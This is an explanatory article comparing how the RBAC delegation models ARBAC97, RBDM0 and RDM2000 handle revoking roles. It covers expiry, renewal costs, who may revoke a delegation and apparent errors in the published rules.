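# Revocation in role-based delegation models: RBDM0, RDM2000 and ARBAC97

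## Roles, members and delegation

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of deciding who may do what in a computer system. Administrators attach permissions to roles, such as physician or project supervisor, and users receive those permissions by being members of the roles. The idea goes back to the multi-user systems of the 1970s. RBAC suits large organisations because job functions change more slowly than the people who fill them. When someone moves to another post, an administrator moves that person from one role to another without changing the permissions of either role.

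Revocation means removing a user from a role. It is simple when one administrator makes every assignment by hand, harder when roles inherit permissions from one another, and harder still when members can delegate their roles to colleagues, who may delegate them further. ARBAC97, RBDM0 and RDM2000, three formal models published between 1999 and 2003, give rules for these cases. All three build on an earlier model, RBAC96, and share most of its vocabulary.

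### The common base: RBAC96

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out a family of four models that later writers call RBAC96. The base model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). A role is a job function or job title, together with the authority and responsibility that go with it. A permission is an approval to use one or more objects in a particular way, for example to credit an account. Two relations join the sets:

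- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment. The pair (u, r) is in UA when user u has an assignment to role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment, which does the same for permissions.

Both are many-to-many: a user can have several roles and a role several users.

A session is a period of use in which a user has activated some of their roles and has the permissions of all of them. A user may have several sessions open at once, with different roles active in each, and can leave a powerful role inactive until a task requires it. Because a user can be a member of a role without using it, a system can check membership either when the user activates the role or when they use its permissions.

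The second model in the family adds a role hierarchy, a partial order on roles written ≥. If x ≥ y, then x has all the permissions of y. In a hospital, physician is senior to health-care provider, and primary-care physician is senior to physician, so a primary-care physician has the permissions of all three roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) describes the same order, in which senior roles acquire the permissions of their juniors and junior roles acquire the members of their seniors. The third model adds constraints, such as a ban on one person being both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, and the fourth combines hierarchy and constraints.

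In a role hierarchy, a user can be an explicit or implicit member of a role. A user u is an explicit member of role x if the pair (u, x) is in UA, and an implicit member if UA contains (u, x′) for some role x′ senior to x. The primary-care physician is an explicit member of that role and an implicit member of physician, even without a UA entry linking her to physician. If an administrator also assigns her to physician directly, she is both an explicit and an implicit member of it and has two independent grounds for physician's permissions.

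### Assignment by an administrator: ARBAC97

A large enterprise may have hundreds or thousands of roles and tens or hundreds of thousands of users, which is more than a small central team can manage. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposes using RBAC to administer RBAC itself. It adds administrative roles, whose members may change specified parts of the system. The model has one part for assigning users to roles (URA97), which governs a user's membership, one for assigning permissions to roles (PRA97) and one for arranging roles in a hierarchy (RRA97). URA97, PRA97 and an outline of RRA97 date from 1997. RRA97 was completed in 1998, and the full description of the model appeared in February 1999.

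In ARBAC97, the central relation for assigning users to roles is can_assign ⊆ AR × CR × 2^R, where AR is the set of administrative roles, CR the set of prerequisite conditions and 2^R the set of all subsets of R. A triple (x, y, Z) in this relation means that a member of administrative role x, or of a role senior to x, may assign a user who satisfies condition y to any role in Z. A prerequisite condition tests the user's current roles, including those held implicitly through a senior role. It combines statements of the form "is a member of this role" and "is not a member of that role" using *and* and *or*.

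The worked example is an engineering department in which everyone belongs to the role ED. Project 1 has a basic engineer role (E1). Production engineer (PE1) and quality engineer (QE1) rank above E1, and project lead ranks above both. Alice belongs to the administrative role of project security officer (PSO1), whose members may assign any member of ED to E1, PE1 or QE1. She can therefore make Bob, who is in ED, a production engineer but not project lead. She cannot give Charlie, who is outside ED, any role in the project. A stricter policy can require that candidates for PE1 be in ED but not in QE1, and that candidates for QE1 be in ED but not in PE1. Alice can then assign Bob to either role but not both.

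In older discretionary systems, the owner of a file can give access to anyone they like. Alice does not own the roles she grants, and Sandhu and colleagues write that granting membership in a role is "specifically not done at the grantor's whim". When she makes Bob a production engineer, she is carrying out a decision based on the organisation's need for him in that role.

### Delegation by a member: RBDM0

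*A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* (Barka and Sandhu, 2000) introduces RBDM0, or role-based delegation model zero, and presents it as the first attempt to model role-based delegation between users. The paper starts from cases such as a professor lending a secretary the office key to do some filing, without going through a security officer. The model is meant to let work continue while a member is away, without calling in an administrator each time.

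RBDM0 divides the user assignment (UA) into UAO, which holds the original members, whom an administrator placed in the role, and UAD, which holds the delegated members, whom another member placed there. Formally, UA = UAO ∪ UAD and UAO ∩ UAD = ∅, so nobody is both an original and a delegated member of the same role. Both kinds of member have all the role's permissions.

The relation can-delegate ⊆ R × R determines who may delegate to whom. If it contains (a, b), any original member of role a may make any original member of role b a delegated member of a. Suppose the department lets professors delegate to secretaries and teaching assistants but not to students. Then can-delegate contains (professor, secretary) and (professor, teaching assistant) but not (professor, student). When Alice, a professor, delegates her role to Bob, a secretary, the pair (Bob, professor) is added to UAD. Bob's own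 role serves the same purpose as a prerequisite condition in URA97, though can-delegate can test for only one role at a time.

Four assumptions keep the model small:

- Roles are flat, so none inherits from another.
- Delegation is total: the delegator passes on every permission of the role or delegates nothing.
- It has one step, so Bob cannot pass the professor role to anyone else.
- No one can delegate a role to another member of that same role, which Barka and Sandhu regard as meaningless. They keep this assumption throughout and relax the other three in a series of sketched extensions.

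The extension of RBDM0 to two-step delegation adds a third set, UADD, for members who received the role from a delegated member and are therefore two steps from an original member. Neither UAD nor UADD records who delegated the role, so the entry (Bob, professor) would be the same whichever professor had made it.

### The delegation tree: RDM2000

Longhua Zhang, Gail-Joon Ahn and Bei-Tseng Chu, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, introduced RDM2000 in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation* (2001). It extends RBDM0 with role hierarchies and multi-step delegation. Their main complaint about RBDM0, set out in the full account, *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (2003), is that it never formalised the relationship between UAO and UAD. They argue that features such as multi-step delegation cannot be formally defined without it.

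RDM2000 defines a delegation relation, DLGT ⊆ UA × UA, which links one membership to another. The entry ((u, r), (u′, r′)) means that user u, acting in role r, delegated role r′ to user u′. A member may delegate his or her own role or any role junior to it, and so can pass on part of his or her authority if that part exists as a role. Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003) point out in *PBDM* that the unit of delegation in both RBDM0 and RDM2000 is still a role, while users often want to hand over only some of its permissions.

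The example comes from a police department, for which Zhang and his co-authors built a prototype. The most senior role is director (DIR). Each of two policing projects has a project lead role (PL1, PL2). The roles below it include participant officer (PO1, PO2) and collaborator (PC1, PC2), which is for outsiders who need access to project information. All officers belong to the most junior role, PLO. Difficulties in Project 1 require people from both projects to share information, and John, the director, wants Cathy and her staff to handle the collaboration. The force works around the clock, and the collaboration could hardly happen in real time if a security officer had to approve each step. So John delegates PL1 to Cathy and PC2 to David, and Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark and Lewis.

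| Member and role | Source of the membership | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| John, DIR | Assignment by a security officer | 0 |
| Cathy, PL1 | Delegation by John, acting in DIR | 1 |
| David, PC2 | Delegation by John, acting in DIR | 1 |
| Mark, PC1 | Delegation by Cathy, acting in PL1 | 2 |
| Lewis, PC1 | Delegation by Cathy, acting in PL1 | 2 |

These memberships form a delegation tree. Its root is always an original membership, here John's, and each branch is one entry in DLGT. The route from the root to a given membership is its delegation path. Mark's runs from (John, DIR) through (Cathy, PL1) to (Mark, PC1). The number of steps in the path is the depth. RDM2000 also assumes that no one can receive a role if they are already a member of it, explicitly or implicitly. A membership therefore cannot acquire a second delegator, so every delegated membership has exactly one path back to the root.

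RDM2000 authorizes delegation through the relation can_delegate ⊆ R × CR × N, where N is the set of natural numbers. The relation has almost the same name as its RBDM0 counterpart but contains more information. A triple (r, cr, n) allows a member of r, or of a role senior to r, to delegate r or a role junior to it to any user who satisfies the prerequisite condition cr, up to a maximum depth n. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, (PL1, PLO & PO2, 2) allows project leads of Project 1 to delegate to officers who are participant officers in Project 2, to a depth of two. The rule engine in their prototype checks that the delegator's own depth is less than n, so Cathy, at depth 1, passes the check, while Mark, at depth 2, would fail it and could not delegate further.

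The number n limits the length of a delegation chain but not how many people each user can delegate to. To control that, each delegation also has a yes-or-no option that determines whether the recipient may delegate further. John had to set it to yes for Cathy so that she could delegate to Mark and Lewis. Delegation also differs from assignment in that a security officer assigns users while acting in an administrative role, whereas John and Cathy delegate while acting in regular roles. RDM2000 does not allow anyone to delegate an administrative role.

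The hierarchy also allows a user in RDM2000 to be both an original and a delegated member of the same role, whereas RBDM0 keeps the two groups separate. In RDM2000, a user is an original member of r if UAO contains that user's assignment to r or to any role senior to it, and a delegated member if UAD contains such an assignment. For example, suppose a security officer has assigned Deloris to PL1. If John delegates DIR to her, she remains an original member of PL1 and also becomes a delegated member of it, because DIR is senior to PL1.

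### Who counts as a user

The models differ on what a user is. Sandhu and colleagues (1996) define a user as a human being. They note that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", immobile computers or networks, but limit it to people for simplicity. ARBAC97 defines a user more broadly, as "a human being or an autonomous agent". In RBDM0, users are people, because Barka and Sandhu set out to model delegation between humans and leave delegation to or between machines to other work. The RDM2000 paper also defines a user as a human being for simplicity, while acknowledging that agents, machines and networks could be users.

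This choice has little effect on the formulas, because U is a set, and UA, DLGT and both delegation relations work the same way whatever its elements are. It does matter for constraints. A rule that no one may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager fails if one person can log in under two names, so the 1996 paper requires a one-to-one match between user identifiers and people.

### What a revocation rule has to settle

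Suppose now that Cathy should no longer lead Project 1. Her membership in the role could end on a date fixed in advance or only when someone revokes it. Revocation could take effect immediately or the next time she tries to use the role. Someone must also have the authority to revoke her membership. John delegated the role to her, but he may be on leave, and another director may have noticed the problem before he did.

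If Cathy were also a member of a role senior to PL1, she would have PL1's permissions through that role too, so the model needs a rule for whether revoking her membership in PL1 also affects her membership in the senior role. It also needs a rule for Mark and Lewis, who are collaborators on Project 1 only through Cathy. This rule must determine whether they lose their memberships when she loses hers and, if they keep them, who is responsible for them.

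*Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, a companion paper by Barka and Sandhu from December 2000, lists nine characteristics on which delegation schemes can differ, including how long a delegation lasts, who may revoke it and whether revocation cascades to other memberships. RBDM0 has flat roles and single-step delegation, so it needs rules only for when a delegation ends and who may end it. ARBAC97 has a role hierarchy but no delegation between members, so its rules must specify how far up the hierarchy a revocation reaches. RDM2000 has both a hierarchy and chains of delegation, so it needs rules for when a delegation ends, who may end it, and how far a revocation reaches up the hierarchy and down the chain.

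## Revocation by expiry

The simplest way to end a delegation is to set its duration at the start, as RBDM0 requires for every delegation. RBDM0 defines a set of durations, T, and a function UAD → T, which gives each delegated membership exactly one duration. The delegator chooses the duration, and the membership ends automatically when that time runs out. An original member of the role can still end it earlier.

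The function applies only to UAD, so original members have no end date. ARBAC97 has no expiry because neither its relation for assigning users nor its relation for revoking them includes a time. If a project security officer assigns an engineer to a role, the engineer stays in it until an administrator removes him.

The 2000 paper does not define the format of a duration, but Ezedin Barka's 2002 dissertation, *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, treats it as an interval with a start and an end. In his example, the value (10.2, 1300, 24) makes Bob a delegated member for 24 hours from 1 p.m. on 2 October. Bob loses the role at 1 p.m. the next day even if the delegator and the security officer are both away. Since the value includes a start time, a delegator could presumably arrange cover in advance.

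The definitions do not specify how long a membership lasts when two users delegate the same role to the same person for different durations. Suppose two professors delegate their role to Bob, one for a day and the other for a week. UAD is a set of pairs, so it contains only one entry for both delegations, (Bob, professor), and the function can give that entry only one duration.

### The case for and against timeouts

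Barka and Sandhu give two arguments for timeouts: they are self-triggering, so nobody has to remember to revoke, and the system no longer has to keep track of the delegator. If only the delegator could revoke, the system would need a record of who that was, which UAD does not contain. Expiry needs only the membership, its duration and a clock.

Timeouts alone may not be enough to make a system secure. A delegated member who starts misusing a role on the first day of a week-long delegation can do harm for six more days unless another mechanism stops the misuse. The delegator also has to estimate the right length in advance. The recipient keeps the permissions after the task is finished if the estimate is too long, and may lose them before then if it is too short.

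How serious this is depends on the task. A department chair who delegates her role while travelling usually knows when she will be back. A professor who asks a teaching assistant to grade homework may have little idea how long it will take. Zhang and colleagues repeat the warnings about timeouts but consider timeouts extremely useful when the period is short or known in advance, because nobody has to revoke the delegation by hand.

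### Expiry as a scheduled revocation

The duration is optional in RDM2000, and a delegation without one is permanent unless a user revokes it. "Permanent" has a stronger meaning in Barka's dissertation, where a permanent delegation transfers the role. The delegator loses it, the recipient becomes an original member, and only a security officer can remove the recipient. In RDM2000, John remains a director when he delegates to Cathy without a duration, and he can revoke the delegation later.

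If John does set a duration, he must also choose what kind of revocation will take place when it ends. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe expiry as "a scheduled user revocation". Their Rule 10 puts it formally:

`der_can_revoke_auto_expire(u, r, rvk_opt) ← expires(duration(u, r))`

The rule's condition is on the right of the arrow and its result is on the left. The function `duration(u, r)` returns how long user `u`'s delegated membership of role `r` lasts, and `expires` is true once that time has run out. The system may then revoke the membership according to `rvk_opt`, the revocation scheme the delegator chose. This scheme determines, among other things, whether the revocation cascades to memberships delegated onward.

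A user who revokes a membership manually must have a suitable role active in a session. Rule 10 has no such requirement because John made the decision when he delegated the role, so Cathy's membership ends on schedule even if he is on leave that day.

In the police prototype, Deloris Alston, the lead officer of a test project, had a reserve officer, Daniel Cunius, on her team for 30 days. She filled in a form to delegate the participant officer role to him for that period, and the rule engine authorized the request. The log, dated 24 December 2001, records a duration of 30, permission to delegate further, and the code WNDR, which stands for weak noncascading grant-dependent revocation. If the 30 days ran from the log entry, Cunius was due to lose the role on 23 January 2002. Because the revocation was weak and noncascading, expiry would remove him from that role only and would not affect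 anyone to whom he had delegated it.

The log also contains the query to the rule engine, which includes the two officers, their roles and the option to delegate further, but not the duration or the revocation scheme. The engine checked whether Alston had the right role active and was entitled to delegate it, whether Cunius met the prerequisite condition, whether the chain was short enough and whether the delegation broke any constraint. A request for 30 years would have passed the same checks. An organisation can add its own rules to RDM2000, but Zhang and colleagues' rule form for constraints takes only the two users and two roles as arguments. To set a maximum duration, the organisation would first have to make the requested duration available to the rule engine.

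### A long delegation inside a short one

Durations become harder to interpret when a delegated member delegates further. Suppose John delegates PL1 to Cathy on day 0 for 30 days. On day 10, Cathy delegates PC1 to Mark for 60 days, so his duration runs until day 70. Cathy's membership ends on day 30 in any case, but what happens to Mark's depends on the scheme John chose for her expiry.

| Scheme for Cathy's expiry | Cathy in PL1 | Mark in PC1 | Mark's time in the role |
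|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading | Day 0 to day 30 | Day 10 to day 30 | 20 days |
| Noncascading | Day 0 to day 30 | Day 10 to day 70 | 60 days |

With cascading expiry, Mark loses the role when Cathy's delegation expires on day 30, after only 20 of the 60 days she gave him. The scheme Cathy chose when she delegated to Mark does not prevent this, because it applies only when Mark's own duration runs out. With noncascading expiry, Mark remains a collaborator for 40 days after Cathy loses the role. If Cathy had set no duration for Mark, he would keep the role until somebody revoked him, so a 30-day delegation would have led to one with no expiry date.

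By the same reasoning, if nobody revokes anything by hand, a membership in a longer chain ends on the earliest of its own end date and the end dates of the memberships above it whose expiry cascades. A user who wants to know how long their membership will last therefore needs to see the whole delegation path, including whether expiry cascades at each step.

The problem would disappear if a delegation could not outlast the one it came from, but none of the three models requires this. The problem cannot arise in ARBAC97 or basic RBDM0, because neither has onward delegation. The two-step extension of RBDM0 allows onward delegation, but Barka and Sandhu list only the new sets of members and give no rule for durations. Barka's dissertation avoids the problem by dropping multi-step delegation from its temporary models as too complicated. The problem can arise in RDM2000, where the rule that authorizes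 delegation does not compare durations, so Cathy's 60-day delegation is valid.

Such a rule would be easy to write if each delegation carried an end date. *Delegation in the Role Graph Model* (Wang and Osborn, 2006) attaches a label (t, d, C) to each delegation, where t is its expiry time, d the depth of further delegation allowed and C a set of other constraints. With such labels, a system could compare Mark's proposed end date with Cathy's and either refuse the request or bring his end date forward to day 30. Mark would then be out of the role by day 30 whether or not Cathy's expiry cascaded. The choice of scheme would still matter if John revoked Cathy early.

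A drawback of the rule would be that Cathy could not promise Mark more time than she had herself, even if everyone expected John to renew her delegation.

### How short should a duration be?

A shorter duration limits the harm from misuse but requires more renewals. Suppose misuse is equally likely to begin at any moment during a delegation of length T, and only expiry ends it. The misuse then lasts T/2 on average and T at most. If N delegations of length T are always in force and someone renews each one when it expires, there are N/T renewals per unit of time.

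The table applies this to 1,000 delegations. The last column assumes that a person spends 30 seconds on each renewal.

| Duration | Mean exposure | Renewals per day | Reviewing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 33 | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 24,000 | 200 hours |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 288,000 | 2,400 hours |

Shortening the duration from one hour to five minutes cuts the mean exposure to a twelfth and multiplies the renewals by twelve. Renewals always increase by the same factor that exposure falls, because the mean exposure (T/2) multiplied by the renewal rate (N/T) is N/2 for any duration T. The choice of duration therefore depends on how much harm a member can do in a given time and how much work a renewal takes.

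Several assumptions may make the short durations look better than they are. A member who plans the misuse and knows the schedule can start just after a renewal and misuse the role for the whole of T. Harm may also not grow steadily with time. If someone copies a confidential file in the first minute, a five-minute limit comes too late to prevent the damage. The most important assumption is that nobody renews the delegation of a member who is misusing the role.

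### Renewal as a decision

Expiry is attractive partly because it needs no decision on the day. If the work lasts longer than the delegation, however, somebody has to decide whether the member should continue, and the exposure is only T/2 if that person notices the misuse at the first opportunity.

If the reviewer instead notices the misuse with probability p at each renewal, independently of earlier renewals, the misuse survives (1 − p)/p renewals on average, each adding a full period T, so the mean exposure is T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. An hourly review that always detects misuse gives a mean exposure of 30 minutes. A review every five minutes that detects it one time in ten gives 47.5 minutes and requires twelve times as many renewals. Reviewers who must approve thousands of requests are likely to check each one less carefully, so shortening the duration can lengthen the exposure.

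Frequent renewal also works against the purpose of delegation. Barka and Sandhu wanted work to continue while a member was away, but a delegation that expires every hour needs someone available every hour to renew it. If the delegator is away, someone else with the authority to delegate the role must renew it.

Renewal is even more awkward in RDM2000, which has no operation for extending a delegation. Under its assumptions, nobody can receive a role they already belong to, so John cannot delegate PL1 to Cathy again while she has it. He must wait until day 30 and then make a new delegation. If the first delegation had cascading expiry, Mark loses PC1 in between, and Cathy must delegate it to him again.

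With an expiry period of an hour or less, only a machine could handle the number of renewals in the table. Automatic renewal would catch only the problems that the machine checks for. For example, checking whether the member still satisfies the prerequisite condition would deal with a case that Zhang and colleagues mention, in which Mark moves to another division and should lose his delegated role. It would not detect an officer who still meets the condition but misuses the information.

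If the machine renews the membership without checking anything, p is zero and expiry never ends the misuse on its own. The membership continues until someone tells the machine to stop renewing it, and then ends after T/2 on average and T at most. The short duration still guarantees that the membership ends soon after that decision, even if no separate order to revoke gets through, but it no longer limits how long the misuse can continue before the decision is made.

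Automatic renewal also makes every delegated member dependent on the service that performs it. The police prototype sends all delegation requests through a central service, and Zhang and colleagues were already concerned about the processing overhead there and about the server being unavailable in an emergency. They suggest adding more servers. A ten-minute failure would delay a few renewals at most if durations were 30 days, but if they were five minutes, all 1,000 memberships would run out, including those of officers who were using their roles properly.

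## Who may revoke a delegated role

Expiry is automatic, but someone has to act to end a delegation early. If Cathy starts misusing the project lead role in the second week of a 30-day delegation, the model needs a rule for who can remove her. Under grant-dependent revocation, only the user who made the delegation may revoke it. Under grant-independent revocation, someone other than the delegator may also revoke it, and the models differ on who that is.

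### Any original member: RBDM0

Revocation in basic RBDM0 is grant-independent, which means that any original member of a role may revoke any delegated member of it, whoever made the delegation. Suppose Alice and Dave are both professors, and Alice delegates the professor role to Bob, a secretary. Dave may remove Bob from the role without asking Alice, even before the delegation expires.

Barka and Sandhu chose this rule to keep revocation simple. The revoker and the person losing the role are both members of the same role, so the model needs no separate relation for who may revoke whom. Delegated members cannot revoke, so if Dave also delegates the role to Sandy, Bob cannot remove her. The model also has no rule that lets Bob resign from the role. He can stop using it, but an original member has to take it away.

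The rule makes revocation fast, because the first original member to notice Bob behaving badly can remove him. It also risks conflict among the original members, since Dave can undo a delegation that Alice still wants.

Whether Dave should have this power depends partly on what Alice has delegated. Barka and Sandhu's example of a professor lending her office key suggests that he should not, because the key opens only her office. But delegation in RBDM0 is total, so Bob receives every permission of the professor role. If those permissions cover shared student records, Bob can damage records that Dave also relies on, so Dave has a legitimate interest in removing him.

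### What grant dependence requires

Barka and Sandhu treat grant-dependent revocation as an extension of RBDM0. They expect it to make revocation easier to control and to end conflicts between original members. But the system must track every delegator, which they call especially cumbersome with many users. The system also needs a rule for delegations whose delegator has lost the role. Misconduct can continue for a long time if the delegator does nothing.

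The basic model cannot express grant-dependent revocation, because UAD does not record who delegated a role. If Alice delegates the professor role to Bob for a week, the model's contents are the same as if Dave had done so. A grant-dependent rule must let Alice but not Dave revoke the delegation in the first case, and Dave but not Alice in the second, which no rule based only on the model's contents can do.

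One remedy is to store triples such as (Bob, professor, Alice), which record who delegated which role to whom. RDM2000 keeps this information in its DLGT relation. Zhang and colleagues list grant-dependent revocation among the features that RBDM0 could not formalise without such a relation.

The record also affects what happens when Alice and Dave both delegate the professor role to Bob. There are three possibilities:

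- In basic RBDM0, the two delegations share one entry, so Alice can end Dave's delegation along with her own.
- If the system stores triples and revocation is grant-dependent, each delegator can delete only his or her own entry. Bob stays in the role until both have revoked.
- In RDM2000, the second delegation is invalid because Bob is already a member. If Alice made the first one, only she can revoke it under the grant-dependent rule. Bob then loses the role even if Dave still needs him, and Dave has to delegate it to him again.

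A calculation shows how much the choice of who may revoke can matter. Suppose a role has five original members, including the delegators. Each would independently notice Bob's misuse after ten days on average, with the same chance of noticing at any moment. Each also has a 2% chance of revoking Bob for a bad reason if the rules allow it.

| Who must act to remove Bob | Mean time to end misuse | Chance of removal for a bad reason |
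|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five original members | 2 days | 9.6% |
| The only delegator | 10 days | 2% |
| Both of two delegators | 15 days | 0.04% |

The two-day figure is probably optimistic, since people may pay little attention to a delegated member someone else brought in. If the four other members take 100 days each on average, the mean rises to about seven days. That is still shorter than waiting for the delegator alone, but the gain is much smaller and the risk of conflict may be just as high.

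### Revocation rights in RDM2000

RDM2000 supports grant-dependent revocation through the relation can_revokeGD and grant-independent revocation through can_revokeGI. Each relation is a set of roles. Grant-dependent revocation is the default, so a user who can delegate a role can also revoke that delegation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two relations with the police delegation tree, in which John delegated to Cathy and David, and Cathy delegated to Mark and Lewis.

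| Revoking role | Relation | Who may revoke | Whom they may revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | can_revokeGD | John | Cathy, David |
| DIR | can_revokeGI | John | Cathy, David, Mark, Lewis |
| PL1 | can_revokeGD | Cathy | Mark, Lewis |
| PL1 | can_revokeGI | John, Cathy | Mark, Lewis |

The revoker chooses the kind of revocation when making the request. In the police prototype, Deloris Alston can select Daniel Cunius's membership in a display of the delegation tree and choose a grant-dependent scheme from a form. The rule engine then decides whether to authorize the request.

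For a grant-dependent request by user u, acting in role r, to remove user u′ from role r′, Rule 6 sets three conditions:

- u has r active in a session.
- r′ is in can_revokeGD.
- (u, r) is the membership immediately before (u′, r′) in the delegation path.

The last condition restricts revocation to the delegator. The first means the delegator must still belong to the role. If John stops being a director, he can no longer activate DIR and so can no longer revoke Cathy. Nobody else can revoke her under Rule 6 either, because the last condition is true only for John acting in DIR.

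A promotion does not have to cause the same problem. Suppose Deloris delegates PC1 to Lewis while acting in PL1, and then becomes a director. RBAC96 allows users to activate roles they hold implicitly, so she could activate PL1 through DIR and revoke the delegation.

The second condition does not match the examples. In the table, Cathy can remove Mark from PC1 simply because her role, PL1, is in can_revokeGD. Read literally, Rule 6 instead requires the set to contain PC1, the role Mark would lose, so PL1 alone would not be enough. The rule for authorizing delegation avoids this problem by using a third role, which must be junior or equal to the delegator's role and senior or equal to the delegated one. The revocation rules could do the same.

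### Three versions of grant independence

Zhang and colleagues describe grant-independent revocation in incompatible ways. When they introduce the term, they give any original user of the delegating role the power to revoke, which is close to the rule in RBDM0. Under their formal definition of can_revokeGI and their Rule 3, users who come before the delegated member in the delegation path have this power.

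Rule 7, which the engine would apply to a request, has a third version. It requires the revoker, u, to have a role r active, and r′ to be in can_revokeGI. Its last condition is `in((u″, r″), path(u′, r′))`, meaning that some membership (u″, r″) lies on the path of the person losing the role. But u″ and r″ appear nowhere else in the rule, so nothing connects them to the revoker. Every delegation path contains at least one membership, so the condition is always true for a delegated member. The explanation below the rule gives the power to "any original user", but the formula does not require the revoker to be one.

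Mark's membership in PC1 shows how much the versions differ. Cathy delegated it to him while acting in PL1. John is above her in the delegation path and is also an original member of PL1, because he belongs to DIR, which is senior to PL1. The table assumes that Deloris is an original member of PL1 outside the path, that Kevin is a community service officer with no connection to the delegation, and that can_revokeGI contains the necessary roles.

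| Who may revoke Mark? | John | Cathy | Deloris | Kevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any original user of the delegating role | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anyone earlier in the path | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 7 as printed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third version is almost certainly a misprint, since it would let Kevin remove Mark while acting in any role. Replacing (u″, r″) with (u, r) would make the rule match the formal definition by requiring the revoker to be on the path. The worked examples also support the path version, because they list only John and Cathy, not Deloris, as users who may revoke Mark. An implementer has better grounds for choosing the path version, though the first version is the one that extends RBDM0.

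A drawback of the path version is that only the delegator can revoke the first step of a delegation, even with grant-independent revocation, because nobody else is earlier in the path. If John is on leave, another director cannot remove Cathy even when DIR is in can_revokeGI, whereas under the first version any original director could. Mark has two people before him in the path and Cathy has only one, although Cathy has the more powerful role.

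### Why the assigner may not matter

ARBAC97 has no delegation between members, but Sandhu and Bhamidipati (1999), who helped design it, argue in *Role-based administration of user-role assignment* that revocation should not depend on who gave a user the role.

Sandhu and Bhamidipati start from classical discretionary access control, in which the source of a permission matters when someone revokes it. If Alice and Charlie both give Bob the same permission, he keeps Charlie's when Alice revokes hers. If Charlie's own permission came from Alice, it is debatable whether Bob should keep the one Charlie gave him. They add that many commercial products use simpler rules than this theory implies.

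In their counterexample, Alice is an administrator who assigns Bob to a role. The argument has four steps:

1. Organisations place people in roles because of their jobs or tasks, for the benefit of the organisation.
2. Alice therefore assigns Bob because the organisation needs him in the role.
3. If Alice later loses her administrative role, the reason for Bob's membership remains. He should stay, and another administrator, Dorothy, will presumably take over Alice's responsibilities.
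4. If Bob moves to another project, the reason disappears and he should leave the role. It does not matter whether Alice or Dorothy revokes him, or Charlie, who had also assigned him.

In ARBAC97, administrative roles hold the power to revoke, and a relation specifies which of them may revoke users from which regular roles. If Alice and Charlie have both assigned Bob to a role, a single revocation still ends his explicit membership.

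The third step depends on there being someone in Dorothy's position, which is likely under ARBAC97 because members of more senior administrative roles can also revoke. The fourth step depends on the revoker knowing that Bob's circumstances have changed. This is reasonable for a transfer between projects, which administrators would normally hear about.

### When delegation serves the delegator

The first step is much less certain when one member delegates to another. Barka's dissertation describes delegation in RBDM0 as "totally discretionary" and contrasts it with assignment by a security officer. For example, a professor may delegate her role to a secretary to get her own filing done. If the professor leaves the university, the filing ends and the secretary no longer has a reason to be a member of the role. Until then, probably only the professor knows whether the filing is finished, so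 another professor who revoked the delegation might interrupt useful work.

Other delegations fit the argument well. John delegated to Cathy because Project 1 needed help from officers on another project. That need would continue if he retired, and his successor could judge when it had ended. A practical test for separating the two kinds is whether the organisation would still want the recipient in the role if the delegator left. None of the models records the answer, and UAD would contain the same kind of entry for the secretary as for Cathy.

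Misuse, by contrast, gives the organisation a reason to remove someone whatever the delegation was for. If the secretary starts copying student records, it no longer matters that she received the role for a private errand. The ARBAC97 argument therefore supports letting others revoke a role in cases of misuse, but it gives little support for letting them decide when a delegator's task is complete. A single right to revoke covers both decisions, which is one reason neither rule works well in every case.

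### Changing answers in later models

Barka and Sandhu did not settle on one rule. Their framework paper of December 2000 describes a trade-off in which a grant-dependent rule may leave an offender in place for a long time, while a grant-independent rule allows quick removal but may cause friction.

The diagram in that paper pairs grant-dependent revocation with delegations the delegator makes in person, and grant-independent revocation with those an agent makes on the delegator's behalf. The text, however, allows both kinds of revocation for delegations made in person. The diagram's pairing makes some sense because when an agent makes the delegation, it is unclear whether the agent or the absent member counts as the delegator.

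RBDM1, which extends RBDM0 to role hierarchies, has opposite revocation rules in two accounts. In Barka's 2002 dissertation, any original member of the delegated role can revoke the delegation. Suppose Alice, a project lead, delegates her role to Bob, a production engineer. Frank, the director, can revoke Bob's membership because Frank's senior role makes him an implicit original member of the project lead role.

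In the 2004 version, *Role-Based Delegation Model/ Hierarchical Roles (RBDM1)*, Barka and Sandhu allow only the delegator to revoke, so Frank cannot remove Bob. They explicitly follow the discretionary approach that Sandhu had rejected for administrators in 1999, reasoning that Alice acts as an owner of the role when she delegates it. They acknowledge that protection against Bob now depends entirely on Alice, and that letting other original members revoke would reduce the risk.

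Both accounts say that if Alice and Dave each delegate the role to Bob, he keeps it until both have revoked their delegations. This fits the 2004 rule but is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. If Frank can remove Bob from the role altogether, it is unclear why Alice, who is also an original member, can end only her own delegation.

The more basic problem with the 2004 paper is that it adopts a grant-dependent rule without adding the record needed to enforce it. Its definitions are those of RBDM0 with a role hierarchy added. UAD still contains only users and roles, and the relation that authorizes revocation contains pairs of roles, so neither identifies the delegator.

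### Four difficult cases

The table compares the rules using Mark's delegation. Cathy is his delegator, John is above her in the delegation path, and Deloris is an original member of PL1 who is not in the path. The last column assumes that the organisation also uses ARBAC97. A security officer with authority over PC1 could remove Mark because ARBAC97 checks only whether he has an entry in UA, which includes delegated members.

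| Case | Grant-dependent (RDM2000) | Any original member of PL1 | Anyone earlier in the path | Security officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy is absent | Nobody can revoke Mark until she returns | John or Deloris can | John can | Can revoke |
| Cathy has lost PL1 | Nobody can | John or Deloris can | John can | Can revoke |
| Cathy is malicious | Only Cathy can | John or Deloris can | John or Cathy can | Can revoke |
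| Deloris is hostile to Cathy | Deloris cannot | Deloris can | Deloris cannot | Deloris cannot, unless she is also an officer |

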